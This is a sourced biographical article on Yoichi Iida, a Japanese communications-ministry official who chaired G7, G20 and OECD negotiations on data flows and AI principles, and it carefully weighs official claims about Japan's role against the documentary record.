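# Yoichi Iida: career at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications

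## Education, entry into the ministry and early posts, 1988 to 2015

Yoichi Iida (飯田陽一) is a Japanese government official who has worked on international telecommunications and digital policy since 1988, mostly at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC, 総務省) or its predecessor. His public role has mostly been as a chairman. When Japan presided over the G7 in 2016 and 2023 and the G20 in 2019, he chaired the groups of officials who negotiated texts on digital policy and artificial intelligence for ministers and leaders. From January 2020 he also chaired the digital policy committee of the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a body of 38 mostly rich countries that analyses policy and sets non-binding standards.

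The Japanese government presents these texts as a sequence. In *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ*, a prime minister's message to a meeting in Tokyo, Takaichi (2026) traced Japan's part in AI rule-making back to 2016. Sanae Takaichi was the minister in charge of MIC that year, and Japan used its G7 presidency to propose international discussion of AI's effects and of principles for developing it. She described the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 effort that produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, as the continuation of that work. Her message was addressed to the Friends Group, the countries and regions that support the Hiroshima process. By the month of the meeting, the group had 66 members and 38 partner companies and organisations, according to MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026).

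*AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況* (Iida, 2025), a set of slides for a study meeting on internet governance, describes a similar progression from 2016 through the OECD and the G20 to Hiroshima. Both accounts come from people with a stake in showing that continuity. Still, Iida chaired a negotiating group at each of the three Japanese presidencies and stayed with one subject through many changes of government and technology.

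### The ministry

MIC is responsible for telecommunications, broadcasting, local government, elections and statistics. Its duties are so varied because it was formed in January 2001, when Japan reorganised its central government and merged three bodies: the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications (MPT), which Iida had joined in 1988; the Ministry of Home Affairs, which dealt with local government and elections; and the Management and Coordination Agency, which ran the national statistics.

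The merger took place in January 2001, but two of Iida's biographies date it to 2000. One is Asia Tech x Singapore's *Yoichi Iida*, which the technology conference published when he spoke there in May 2025. The other is *Yoichi Iida* from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative whose steering committee he co-chaired. MIC's recruitment feature *経験の幅は、将来の仕事の幅* shows that a colleague, Yosuke Kato, joined MPT in 1998, was still in its secretariat in July 2000, and moved to a bureau of the new ministry in January 2001. The error may have arisen because January 2001 fell within Japan's fiscal year 2000.

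MIC's Global Strategy Bureau handles most of the ministry's international work, much of which is commercial. MIC's *国際戦略局* describes years of effort to persuade other countries to adopt the Japanese standard for digital television, and later to buy Japanese mobile networks, undersea cables and data centres. The ministry also negotiates rules. *ICT国際戦略の推進*, a chapter of its white paper, describes bilateral talks, the G7 and the G20 as places where it tries to shape international frameworks for the digital economy. The International Economic Affairs Division is the contact point for the OECD, Europe and North America. One of its staff, writing in MIC's *霞が関の窓から世界を覗く*, recalled that colleagues were constantly abroad and that foreign officials held small "international conferences" at the office meeting table.

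MIC shares digital policy with other parts of the Japanese government. The Cabinet Office wrote Japan's principles for a human-centred AI society in 2019, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency joined MIC at the G20's digital meetings in September 2025, as Iida recorded in his slides. A Japanese chairman therefore needs a position that several ministries at home can accept before he starts negotiating with foreign delegations.

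### How the G7, the G20 and the OECD agree on a text

The G7 is a forum of seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Each year a different member presides, sets the agenda, and hosts and chairs the meetings at every level, from the officials' working groups up to the summit.

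A typical declaration begins with a draft from the presidency. Officials from each member then negotiate the wording in a working group, usually over several months, and leave only the hardest points for their ministers. The ministers adopt the text at a one- or two-day meeting, and the leaders may take up parts of it at their summit. Every member must accept the text, which is adopted without a vote and is not legally binding.

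The chair of a working group thus has a good deal of influence over what the delegations discuss and in what order, but much less over whether they agree. The presidency also decides what kind of document to aim for. At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, for example, Canada gave up on a single comprehensive communiqué and instead produced short statements on six subjects, including AI.

The G20 works in the same way, but agreement is harder because its membership is larger and more divided, including China, India, Russia and Brazil as well as the G7 countries. When the G20's digital ministers met in Cape Town on 29 September 2025, and its AI task force a day later, the United States and others objected to a ministerial declaration. South Africa, which held the presidency, issued chair's statements instead, as Iida reported. The host issues a chair's statement on its own authority, and the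 other members are not committed to the wording. Any G20 chairman can fail to get a joint text that every member accepts, so whether he gets one matters in judging his work.

The OECD is based on a treaty and has a permanent staff in Paris, the Secretariat, who gather data, write analyses and prepare most drafts. Committees of national delegates discuss and amend these drafts. The OECD Council, on which all member countries sit, adopts any formal recommendation that results. Recommendations are not legally binding, but governments expect one another to act on them.

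The digital committee elected Iida as its chair on 21 November 2019, according to MIC's *Yoichi Iida, Director of International Research and Policy Coordination* (2019). Committees choose their own chairs, so the post does not rotate with a presidency.

An official at Japan's delegation to the OECD in Paris, writing for the ITU Association of Japan (2014), described the job as promoting international rules under Japanese leadership and sending useful foreign policies and OECD findings back to Tokyo. Both duties involved daily dealings with other members and the Secretariat. The official also remarked on how often people there asked for evidence and data rather than sentiment.

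The three bodies also contribute to one another's work. In an interview for *Inside the OECD* (2022), the Polish foreign ministry's collection of conversations with committee chairs, Iida called the OECD the "major knowledge partner" of the G7 and the G20 and said that it supports most of their policy analysis. A G7 or G20 presidency with no secretariat of its own can use the OECD's in Paris, and a chairman who already knows how that secretariat works has an advantage, as Iida had learned early.

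### University, MPT and the OECD Secretariat, 1988 to 1993

Iida graduated from the University of Tokyo in 1988 with a degree in economics and entered MPT the same year. His Asia Tech x Singapore biography is the only source for the degree. His GPAI biography also gives 1988 as the year he entered MPT, which is consistent with his recollection of starting in government in the late 1980s. He has said that he first worked on international telecommunications policy at MPT. His title and division during his first three years there are not public.

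The ministry seconded him to the OECD Secretariat from 1991 to 1993. He worked in the division for information, computer and communications policy, a forerunner of the staff who now support the digital committee. A seconded official remains a member of the home ministry but works for the host organisation, so his job was to prepare papers for all the member governments, not to argue for Japan's position. The available accounts do not cover the subjects he handled.

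By his own account in *Inside the OECD*, Iida mainly gained an understanding of the "multilateral work environment" from the experience. He also wanted to return one day as Japan's delegate to the committee that his division served. When he became its chair more than 25 years later, he described the role as a "dream come true".

Iida's biographies give the remark some support, although people say such things when they take up an honorary post, and the interview was friendly. After he returned in 2001 from a later posting in Germany, he kept to international telecommunications and digital policy, and his chairmanships brought him into regular contact with the OECD, where he had worked as a young man. In the interview he credited OECD staff with "tremendous support and guidance" when he chaired the G7 group in 2016 and the G20 group in 2019. He thought those two experiences had built trust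 between the OECD and the Japanese government and so led to his election.

### Germany, and the years without named posts, 1993 to 2015

From 1998 to 2001 Iida served at the Japanese embassy in Germany. The only source is again the Asia Tech x Singapore biography, which doesn't give his rank or duties. Such a posting is not unusual for an official of a domestic ministry. Kato, the colleague whose career sheet gives the date of the merger, spent three years as a vice-consul in Hong Kong, for example, on loan to the Foreign Ministry.

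Iida left for Germany as an MPT official and returned the year his ministry became part of MIC. He continued to work on international affairs in telecommunications and digital policy. His biographies give no further detail about the fourteen years up to 2015.

Iida's career therefore remains undocumented from 1993 to 1998, between Paris and Germany, and from 2001 to 2015. His biographies list no posts for either period, and neither do the MIC notices that are easiest to find. Older staff lists and personnel announcements on paper may well do so. He probably held several jobs in those years, since Japanese ministries move their career officials often. Kato held seven posts between January 2001 and August 2014. If Iida moved at a similar pace, five or more posts are missing from his record for the same period.

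The published sources do not show where Iida gained the experience to become a chairman. He may have spent those years on OECD business, on bilateral talks with Europe or on promoting Japanese television standards, all of which MIC's international staff handled at one time or another. By 2016 the ministry trusted him to run a G7 negotiation, so his superiors must have seen him do comparable work before.

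### Table of posts

Each date in the table below is one when a source records him in that post. Except where the table gives a span of years, these are not appointment dates, and he may have held the title for some time before or after. The table omits his chairmanships, which he held alongside these posts.

| Date attested | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Entry into MPT | Asia Tech x Singapore; GPAI |
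| 1991–1993 | OECD Secretariat, on secondment | Asia Tech x Singapore; early 1990s in *Inside the OECD* |
| 1993–1998 | No post documented | |
| 1998–2001 | Japanese embassy in Germany | Asia Tech x Singapore |
| 2001–2015 | International telecommunications and digital policy; no post documented | Asia Tech x Singapore |
| November 2019 | Director of International Research and Policy Coordination, MIC | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
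| Undated, after January 2020 | Deputy Director-General for G7/G20 Relations, MIC | GPAI |
| April and June 2024 | Assistant Vice-Minister for International Affairs, MIC | Treated with the Hiroshima AI Process, below |
| February 2025 | Special negotiator (特別交渉官), MIC | MIC's *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025) |
| May 2025 | Special Policy Adviser to the Minister for International Affairs, MIC | Asia Tech x Singapore |
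| November 2025 | Adviser (参与), MIC | Iida |

The GPAI biography lists his chairmanships of 2016, 2019 and 2020 but none from 2023, so it was probably written before the Hiroshima work. The two adviser titles of 2025 may well refer to the same post, once in English and once in Japanese. The special negotiator title comes from a March 2025 ministry document on the Friends Group meeting he had chaired in Tokyo the month before.

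### Another official of the same name

A different Yoichi Iida became Japan's National Cyber Director and Deputy National Security Advisor on 1 July 2025, after 33 years at METI working on trade, industry and export controls. According to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Mr Iida Yoichi*, he was born on 6 March 1966 and holds an engineering degree from the University of Tokyo and a master's degree from Duke University.

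The two names are also identical in Japanese. METI's *人事異動*, a staff list of 31 March 2021, lists 飯田陽一 as head of the Trade and Economic Cooperation Bureau, a post that also appears in the cyber director's biography. The MIC official writes his name with the same four characters on his slides. He was already chairing the OECD committee on the date of the METI list.

The two officials are easy to confuse because both studied at the University of Tokyo, rose through the international side of an economic ministry, and have spoken at technology conferences in Singapore. A Japanese personnel notice with the name 飯田陽一 is evidence about the MIC official only if it also identifies his ministry or one of his known posts.

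## Chairing the G7 and G20 digital groups, 2016 and 2019

In 2016 Iida chaired the working group that prepared a G7 meeting of ministers for information and communications technology (ICT) in Takamatsu, Japan. The group dealt with the movement of data across borders and with principles for AI. The G7 reached agreement on data that year but left AI principles for later. In 2019 Iida chaired the group's G20 counterpart, the Digital Economy Task Force, which dealt with the same two subjects. The G20 agreed on AI principles that year, but its members were divided over data.

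### The Takamatsu meeting, April 2016

The ministers met on 29 and 30 April 2016. It was the G7's first ICT ministerial in 21 years, so Iida's group had no recent declaration to revise. Kathy Brown, then head of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, took part in a parallel conference. She mentioned "months of preparatory work" in CircleID's *Reflections on the G7 ICT Ministers Meeting in Japan* (2016).

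The ministers adopted a charter of goals for the next 10 to 15 years, a joint declaration of actions, and an annex of projects that individual members invited the others to join. According to Iida's GPAI biography, his group discussed the declaration, including its passage on the free flow of information. Nobody has published the drafts, so readers cannot tell which delegation wrote which sentence.

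The G7's *Charter for the Digitally Connected World* makes the free flow of information a principle but requires it to respect "applicable frameworks for privacy and data protection". In the more specific joint declaration, the G7 (2016) opposed data localisation requirements, which oblige companies to keep data or servers inside a country, where these are "unjustifiable taking into account legitimate public policy objectives". Each government could still defend its own rules under that wording, but it had to give a reason. The ministers also opposed laws that make companies hand over the source code of mass-market software before selling it.

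### Takaichi's proposal on AI

On the first day Takaichi presented eight principles for developing AI: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Japan gave the delegations a single page setting them out, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. Controllability meant that humans could keep control of an AI system, and transparency meant that they could explain and verify its behaviour. The proposal concerned AI "to be networked", because MIC expected the effects of AI to multiply once systems were connected. Its model for an international text was the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security.

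The proposal grew out of a conference of experts that MIC had convened. Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo chaired the conference, whose 37 members came from the sciences, engineering, the humanities and the social sciences. According to MIC, they first met on 2 February 2016 and issued an interim report on 15 April, two weeks before the Takamatsu meeting. In a column that October, IIMA, a Tokyo research institute, traced Takaichi's proposal to the "immediate tasks" in that report.

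The G7 did not adopt the eight principles. The joint declaration mentions AI only in a list of emerging technologies, alongside robotics and 5G. In the annex, the G7 (2016) recorded that Japan, Germany and Italy welcomed work on "possible principles in development of networked AI"; the other members did not add their names. At the time, the ministry distinguished between what the G7 had agreed and what Japan had proposed. MIC's *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016) uses "we agreed" for the opposition to data localisation and "Japan proposed" for the study of AI. MIC's *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting* also lists the page of principles separately from the adopted texts, as "distributed material".

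Later Japanese accounts describe stronger support for Takaichi's proposal. Tsuchiya (2018), in the MIC slides *Towards AI Network Society*, wrote that the participating countries agreed to it, and IIMA wrote that the ministers endorsed it. They probably did agree to continue discussions, since Takaichi told reporters after the first day that she had general support for this (The Japan Times, 2016). At the closing press conference, the British minister Ed Vaizey went a little further and offered to work with Japan on refining the principles, although Britain had not joined the entry in the annex (MIC, transcript of the *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference*, 2016).

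The GPAI biography says Iida's working group "also proposed an international discussion on AI principles". The 2016 documents attribute that proposal to Japan and its minister. The officials negotiated the text for adoption, including the annex, where two other governments put their names beside Japan's. Another senior official, Makiko Yamada, was also involved. In 2019, by then a vice-minister at MIC, she recalled that she had been "in charge of this discussion", according to the transcript of an OECD session in Berlin, the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

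### From Takamatsu to the OECD AI Principles, 2016 to 2019

Italy's support was useful because Italy held the next G7 presidency. The members reviewed their progress in December 2016, and MIC's *Follow up Report of the Charter and the Joint Declaration* stated that "Japan and some G7 members" planned to pursue development principles with the OECD and other organisations. In July 2017 MIC's expert conference issued draft guidelines for AI research and development. They added a ninth principle to the original eight, "collaboration", which meant that developers should consider whether their systems could work with others. The guidelines were to be non-binding and technology-neutral, and were not to burden developers too heavily.

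At their meeting in Turin in September 2017, the G7 ministers adopted a shared vision of "human-centric" AI. In an annex, the G7 (2017) credited Takamatsu with starting the debate and cited the work of MIC's experts. But seventeen months after Takaichi's proposal, the G7 still had no principles, and the ministers recognised only a need for "further information sharing and discussion", with support from the OECD.

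The OECD and MIC then held a conference in Paris in October 2017 which, by Yamada's account, drew more than 300 experts and policymakers. Karine Perset, an OECD official working on AI policy, told the Berlin session that these events had led to a broad consensus on the need for high-level principles. In May 2018 the OECD convened an expert group, AIGO, with members from about 20 governments and from business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community. Japanese experts took part. The OECD adopted the resulting AI Principles on 22 May 2019 (Informa Connect, *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). All 36 member countries at the time and six partner countries accepted them.

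Perset said that the OECD's work on AI began after the 2016 G7 meeting, with Japan's encouragement. This is stronger evidence of Japan's role than the ministry's own account, because it comes from the organisation that did the drafting. But it is not fully independent, because MIC had supported the OECD's work and Iida was moderating the session.

Japan's influence on the content is harder to establish. Transparency, security, safety and accountability all appear in the titles of the OECD's five principles. Privacy became part of a broader principle on human-centred values. Human control, a separate principle in 2016, became only an example of a safeguard, the "capacity for human determination", and user assistance no longer appeared in the headings. The OECD also widened the audience from researchers and developers, for whom Japan's page was meant, to "AI actors", who include organisations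 that deploy and operate a system. Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, a member of AIGO, singled out that change as unique.

Yamada called the 2016 list "not bad for the first trial", which seems fair. But Microsoft and the engineers' association IEEE were also working on AI principles in those years, so the OECD did not necessarily take a shared heading from Japan. Japan contributed more clearly by raising the subject early and continuing to support the OECD's work on it.

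### The G20 task force and the G20 AI Principles

The G20 began discussing the digital economy under China's presidency in 2016, and its digital ministers first met in Germany in 2017. Japan hosted their first joint meeting with the trade ministers in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June 2019. Masatoshi Ishida of MIC, Hiroshige Seko of METI and Taro Kono of the Foreign Ministry chaired it together.

In slides he presented for MIC in July 2019, Iida gave his title as co-chair (共同議長) of the task force, whereas the GPAI biography uses only the word "chaired". The slides do not name the other co-chair, who probably came from METI, given that ministry's part in the meeting.

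The task force's agenda had six items: Japan's vision of a human-centred "Society 5.0", data flows, AI, flexible regulation, digital security, and inclusion. The digital part of the ministers' statement covers the same subjects in the same order under its first six headings. Japan used its control of the agenda to give AI and data a section each.

The G20 ministers attached the OECD's AI principles to their statement as the "G20 AI Principles", eighteen days after the OECD had adopted them. Japan had not asked the G20 to write anything new on AI. When Perset described the two sets of principles as similar, Iida corrected her, saying they were "identical" and that the G20 owed the achievement fully to the OECD.

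As published by the G20 (2019), the annex has two parts. The first contains the five principles for people and organisations that build or use AI:

- AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and put safeguards in place to that end.
- They should be open about their systems, so that people know when they are dealing with AI and can challenge a decision that harms them.
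- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, with records of data and decisions that allow others to trace what happened.
- AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems.

The second part contains recommendations to governments on investment in research, access to data and infrastructure, rules that allow experiments, training and support for workers, and international cooperation.

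Iida was right about the wording, but the G20 gave the two parts different standing. It "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. The G20's members therefore backed a standard for AI actors but avoided a similar commitment about their own policies. One reason may be that the recommendations call on governments to work together "in the OECD", to which many G20 members did not belong.

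The difference mattered most to China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which were neither OECD members nor among the six partners. Through the G20 they accepted the principles in the OECD's Recommendation, including the one on human rights and democratic values, without joining the Recommendation itself. Iida reported in his slides that developing countries at Tsukuba also raised fears that AI would destroy jobs and widen inequality. In their statement, the ministers promised "special attention" to including developing countries.

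The principles are not binding, and a government's support for them is weak evidence of how it acts. At the Berlin session, Robert Strayer, a US State Department official, praised Japan's work in the G20. In the same speech, he accused China, which had supported the principles five months earlier, of using facial recognition to pick out people for prison camps. Still, according to Iida, the chair's statement from the 2025 digital ministers' meeting in Cape Town reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles.

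### Data Free Flow with Trust

Prime Minister Shinzo Abe introduced Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT) at the World Economic Forum in January 2019. The idea is that data should cross borders freely where people can trust the protection of privacy, security and intellectual property. Governments disagreed about what creates that trust. According to Iida, several governments at Tsukuba stressed protecting personal data, while others said that free flow required security and described their own cybersecurity laws.

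The ministers' statement accommodates both positions. The ministers linked DFFT to economic opportunity, but they also acknowledged that free flow "raises certain challenges" and required respect for legal frameworks "both domestic and international". A country that keeps data at home by law could accept this, since its law is a domestic legal framework. The passage omits the opposition to unjustified data localisation that the G7 had agreed in 2016. The European Union supported DFFT as a flow of data "among countries with high levels of privacy protection" in a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS, titled *EU Member States G20 Digital Economy and Trade Ministerial* (2019).

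Later that month the G20 leaders included DFFT in their Osaka declaration, in a section that also welcomed the AI Principles. According to the GPAI biography, the task force prepared the language for both the ministers and the leaders. Iida's slides are consistent with this, as they show the main elements of the ministers' statement reappearing in the leaders' text.

Countries split openly over a separate document. On 28 June, at a special event during the Osaka summit, Abe launched the "Osaka Track", a process intended to speed up World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiations on electronic commerce and data flows. Twenty-four signatories backed it, including China and Russia, but India, Indonesia and South Africa did not sign, according to The Japan Times (2019). A senior Japanese official told the newspaper that the government had downgraded the launch to a side event to avoid isolating undecided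 countries.

The three had overlapping reasons. Digital Watch's *The G20 Osaka Data Track raises controversy* lists the fear that a smaller group would undermine talks among all WTO members, developing countries' wish to remain free to make their own data policy, and the conflict with data localisation rules such as India's. According to the Takshashila Institution's *What does refusal to sign the Osaka Track mean for India?*, Indian officials regarded data as national wealth and wanted first to understand the consequences of letting it flow freely. An Indonesian official, Rizal Affandi Lukman, gave a narrower explanation in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's G20 abstention result of data protection concerns* (2019), saying that his government was still examining the requirements for electronic commerce, including how to tax cross-border transactions.

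All three countries belonged to the G20, which had accepted the DFFT passages in the ministers' and leaders' texts, but they would not accept a negotiation based on the phrase. Although China signed, Palit (2019) found that it wanted more discussion before data flows became part of the WTO talks, a position close to that of the three countries that did not sign.

### Did Iida "lead the discussion"?

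According to his Asia Tech x Singapore biography, Iida "led the discussion toward adoption" of the G20 AI Principles. This accurately describes a chairman's job, and Audrey Plonk, head of the OECD's digital economy policy division, confirmed it at the time, saying in Berlin that he "led the G20 discussions on AI". She was introducing him as the incoming chair of the committee her division serves, so she was likely to be generous.

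Iida and his co-chair can take credit for running the meetings and bringing a divided membership to a joint text, something the G20's digital ministers failed to do in 2025. They may also have found the wording that separated "supports" from "takes note", though a delegation could equally have proposed it. Iida's experience of 2016 and his contacts at the OECD must have helped him bring a text from Paris into the G20 within weeks.

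The content of the principles came from other people. Plonk's division developed them with AIGO's experts and the governments that negotiated the final wording. Sudo's conference had supplied Japan's first draft, and Takaichi had used her political influence to promote it when few ministers were discussing AI. Iida also had help from other delegations in 2019, and told Strayer that he had enjoyed "very strong support" from the US government during the G20 work. The United States backed the text and most of the G20 had just adopted the principles at the OECD, so he had to persuade only the remaining minority.

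## Chair of the OECD's digital policy committee, from 2020

The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), now the Digital Policy Committee (DPC), elected Iida as its chair on 21 November 2019, the first day of its 80th session in Paris. He took over in January 2020 and still listed the post among his titles on slides he presented in November 2025. It is his longest documented chairmanship, at nearly six years by that date.

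### What the committee does

The committee studies and measures how digital technology affects economies and societies, and develops policies and standards for governments. Its subjects include AI, privacy, digital security and communication networks. Delegates meet twice a year, and companies send representatives, according to Business at OECD's *Digital Policy Committee*. Trade unions, civil society groups and internet engineers also take part. The committee gave the last two a formal role in 2008, which was early for an international organisation, as OECD (2024) noted in a paper for its Council.

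Specialists from the member countries do the detailed work in working parties, which are standing groups under the committee. In 2019 the committee split its working party on security and privacy into two, one for digital security and one for data governance and privacy. Another working party deals with communication networks, and a new one on AI governance was due to start work in 2022. The committee also sets up temporary groups of outside experts. By 2022 its network of AI experts had more than 300 members.

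OECD (2025) illustrates the usual division of labour between delegates and the Secretariat. The committee approved the paper and released it from restricted circulation in November 2025, and the Secretariat prepared it for publication. Decisions require consensus, so one determined country can hold up a text.

In his interview for *Inside the OECD*, Iida said that he and the Secretariat dealt with this by putting each draft on the delegates' online platform as early as possible, so that governments had time to form a view. When comments came in, they worked out several ways to reach agreement, tested them with the Bureau (a small group of delegates who help the chair run the committee), and revised the proposal before it went to the full committee. Meanwhile, he and the Secretariat spoke directly with the countries that had raised concerns, hoping to win their support before the meeting.

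Almost all of this happens in private. The OECD publishes the finished texts but not the discussions behind them, so it is rarely possible to tell whether a compromise came from the chair, the Secretariat or a delegation. Iida gave the Secretariat much of the credit. He said it "integrates the different views from across countries", and that a chair could succeed only with good "chemistry" between chair and Secretariat.

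### Election and term

MIC's interest in shaping international rules gave it reason to want the post. Japan already had a place in the committee's leadership through Toshiya Jitsuzumi, a Chuo University professor who was a vice-chair in 2018 and 2019, according to IMMAA's *Toshiya Jitsuzumi*. Iida credited his G7 and G20 work for his selection. The number of candidates and the details of the vote are not public.

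The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced that the committee had elected Iida chair "for 2020". That wording suggests a one-year term, which the members must then have renewed several times, because the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, still introduced him as chair in April 2024 (*In Conversation with Yoichi Iida*).

It is unclear whether he still chairs the committee in 2026. His November 2025 slides are the latest dated evidence that he did, and no announcement of a successor is readily available.

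### His three priorities

Iida named three priorities in the 2022 interview:

- to keep the committee's lead in the core subjects of digital policy, such as privacy, security and communication infrastructure;
- to work with the chairs of other OECD committees, so that their work on digital subjects was consistent;
- to keep the committee's reports and standards useful to policymakers.

The list follows closely from the committee's mandate, and any chair might have given much the same one. The second item was perhaps the most practical. By 2022 the OECD's committees on health, trade, competition and employment were all dealing with digital questions, and they could easily have duplicated or contradicted the digital committee's work. To prevent this, Iida mainly used "Going Digital", a project that the committee had led since 2017 with other parts of the OECD. He also held extended Bureau meetings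 twice a year to keep the working parties informed, and the committee began reviewing all their mandates at the same time.

On the third priority, the committee reviewed its older Recommendations and proposed archiving some of them. Iida thought it would be useful to monitor in depth how governments carried out all of these Recommendations, but said that the committee had to choose how to use its limited resources. Without monitoring, the committee cannot easily tell whether its non-binding standards have changed anything. He also wanted more work on the link between digital technology and climate change.

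The OECD's members have a reputation for being "like-minded", and in the interview Iida counted their shared values as one of its main strengths. But he also said that they differed in important ways on digital policy, most noticeably on cross-border data flows, and he expected agreement to become harder. He had seen the G20 divide more sharply over data in 2019.

### The committee's work, 2020 to 2022

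Iida listed the committee's main results from the two years before the interview. They included three Recommendations, on broadband, children in the digital environment and data governance. He called all three new, but elsewhere in the interview he described the first two as updates of existing texts. The committee also published reports on national AI policies and tools for trustworthy AI, and a framework for classifying AI systems, which Iida said helped users understand and assess the risks.

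The committee also agreed on a standard form that online services could use to report how they handle terrorist and violent extremist content. All 38 member countries supported the form, but companies did not have to use it. The OECD later took a similar approach with AI developers in the reporting framework that grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process.

### The Gran Canaria ministerial, December 2022

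Every several years, ministers meet as the committee for a few days to set its direction. They met in Ottawa in 1998, Seoul in 2008 and Cancún in 2016. The fourth meeting was in Gran Canaria, Spain, on 14 and 15 December 2022. Although it was formally a session of Iida's committee, Nadia Calviño, Spain's first vice-president, chaired it. The five vice-chairs were Japan, Denmark, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

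The ministers adopted two declarations. The first, which took two years to prepare, addressed the fear that foreign governments will obtain personal data from the companies that hold it, a long-standing obstacle to data flows. In it, the members and the European Union recognised that they all follow the same principles for protecting privacy when their police and security services seek such data. The OECD's *Chair's summary* (2022) records that speakers saw the declaration as a "springboard" for further work on data free flow with trust. It is not binding and describes safeguards that the governments believed they already had. It is useful mostly because it reassures other countries, and companies, that data sent to an OECD member is reasonably safe.

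The second declaration was a broad statement on a "trusted, sustainable and inclusive digital future". Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania joined the members and the EU in adopting it. The committee also brought to the meeting four Recommendations on digital security and the results of a Going Digital project on data governance. It had worked on that project with more than ten other OECD bodies.

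Iida's part in this is documented only in outline. In the interview, given between February and June 2022, he said the working parties were commenting on plans for the ministerial, so he was overseeing at least some of the preparation. Japan's official account, METI's *Mr. Hirai Hirohide, Vice-Minister for International Affairs, Attends OECD Digital Economy Ministerial* (2022), lists Hirohide Hirai of METI, Ayano Kunimitsu of MIC and Shuhei Oshima of the privacy regulator as Japan's representatives, but not Iida. He may have attended as the committee's chair, a role in which he would not have represented Japan.

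The distinction mattered in Gran Canaria because Japan had its own proposal. Hirai called for a permanent forum where companies, researchers and officials would work on practical obstacles to moving data across borders. In 2023 the OECD launched a community of experts on data free flow with trust that closely resembles his proposal. According to Iida, it has 300 experts from more than 40 jurisdictions, with projects on international payments, health data, supply chains and technologies that protect privacy while data is in use.

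Iida had advised future chairs to remain neutral "beyond the position of your own government". In this case, the committee he chaired was working on an idea that Japan had introduced and that he had negotiated into G20 texts. The other members also had to accept the work, and a minister from any of them could have objected, so this overlap is not evidence of bias. But Japan clearly benefited from having a chairman who knew the subject so well.

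### The revised AI Principles and the new name

The OECD revised its 2019 AI Principles in May 2024, at the annual meeting of its ministerial council. Japan presided over the council that year, and the OECD listed Prime Minister Fumio Kishida as chair.

The revision kept the five principles but updated them for generative AI, which had spread quickly since late 2022. Under the revised text, which gave more weight to safety, people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The revision also addressed misleading information and environmental sustainability. By April 2024, just before the revision, 46 governments had accepted the Recommendation, four more than in 2019.

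In his 2025 slides, Iida listed the revision in a timeline headed "Japan's contribution" to international rules on AI. His own contribution is harder to establish. The Recommendation falls within his committee's field, and the committee met on 3 and 4 April 2024, a month before the ministers met. As chair, he would normally have helped settle any remaining disagreement over the draft, but no public source describes him doing so, and the working party on AI governance had its own chair and specialists.

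There is even less evidence about the committee's change of name. It was still called CDEP at Gran Canaria in December 2022 but had become the Digital Policy Committee by its meeting in April 2024, when CSIS was still using the old name. The OECD's 2024 paper for the Council mentions the change only in a footnote and gives no reason. Dropping the word "economy" suits a committee whose subjects by then included disinformation and children's safety. Iida was chair at the time, but it is not known whether he proposed the new name.

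According to his slides, the working party on data governance and privacy later studied brain-reading technology, ways to check children's ages online, and the collection of data for training AI. Its members also compared how their governments had responded to new language models such as China's DeepSeek-R1.

### The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence

Iida also held an international office in GPAI during these years. Canada and France initiated GPAI, which began in 2020 with 15 members. Members had to share the values of the OECD's AI Recommendation. GPAI's experts from universities, companies and civil society ran practical projects on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation, while the OECD concentrated on policy.

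Japan hosted GPAI's summit in Tokyo in November 2022, where Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye joined, bringing the membership to 29. Soon afterwards, Iida and Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud, the head of GPAI's secretariat, presented the partnership at a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. Participants asked whether GPAI overlapped with other bodies, and were told that it did not make policy and that its projects complemented the OECD's work.

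Japan was still lead chair when the forum met again in October 2023, with India due to follow. According to the automated summary in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), Iida used that session to argue for a centre in Tokyo to support GPAI's experts, alongside the existing ones in Paris and Montreal. He said the Japanese government would provide money and staff. The centre is now part of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a research institute under MIC. Of the results in this period, the centre has the clearest evidence of Iida arguing for it in public beforehand, though he was presenting his government's plan.

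Sources disagree about Iida's title at GPAI. He is listed as co-chair of the steering committee in his GPAI biography and the transcript of the 2023 session, but CSIS called him chair of the "Executive Committee" in April 2024. The first title is almost certainly right. Inma Martinez, who introduced him at the 2023 session, chaired GPAI's expert group and knew its structure well. At the same session, the head of the secretariat, Alan Paic, listed the governing bodies as a ministerial council, an executive council, a steering committee and the expert group. There was no executive committee. CSIS may have confused the steering committee with the executive council, on which only governments sat. Governments and experts met on the steering committee, so Iida's job there was to keep them working together.

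In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD's work on AI became a single partnership, which kept the GPAI name and is based at the OECD. *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, acknowledged that the two had been "aligned in purpose, but not yet integrated". All GPAI members, including those outside the OECD, now take part on an equal footing. The partnership had 46 participating countries and regions in April 2026, according to NICT's *What is GPAI?*.

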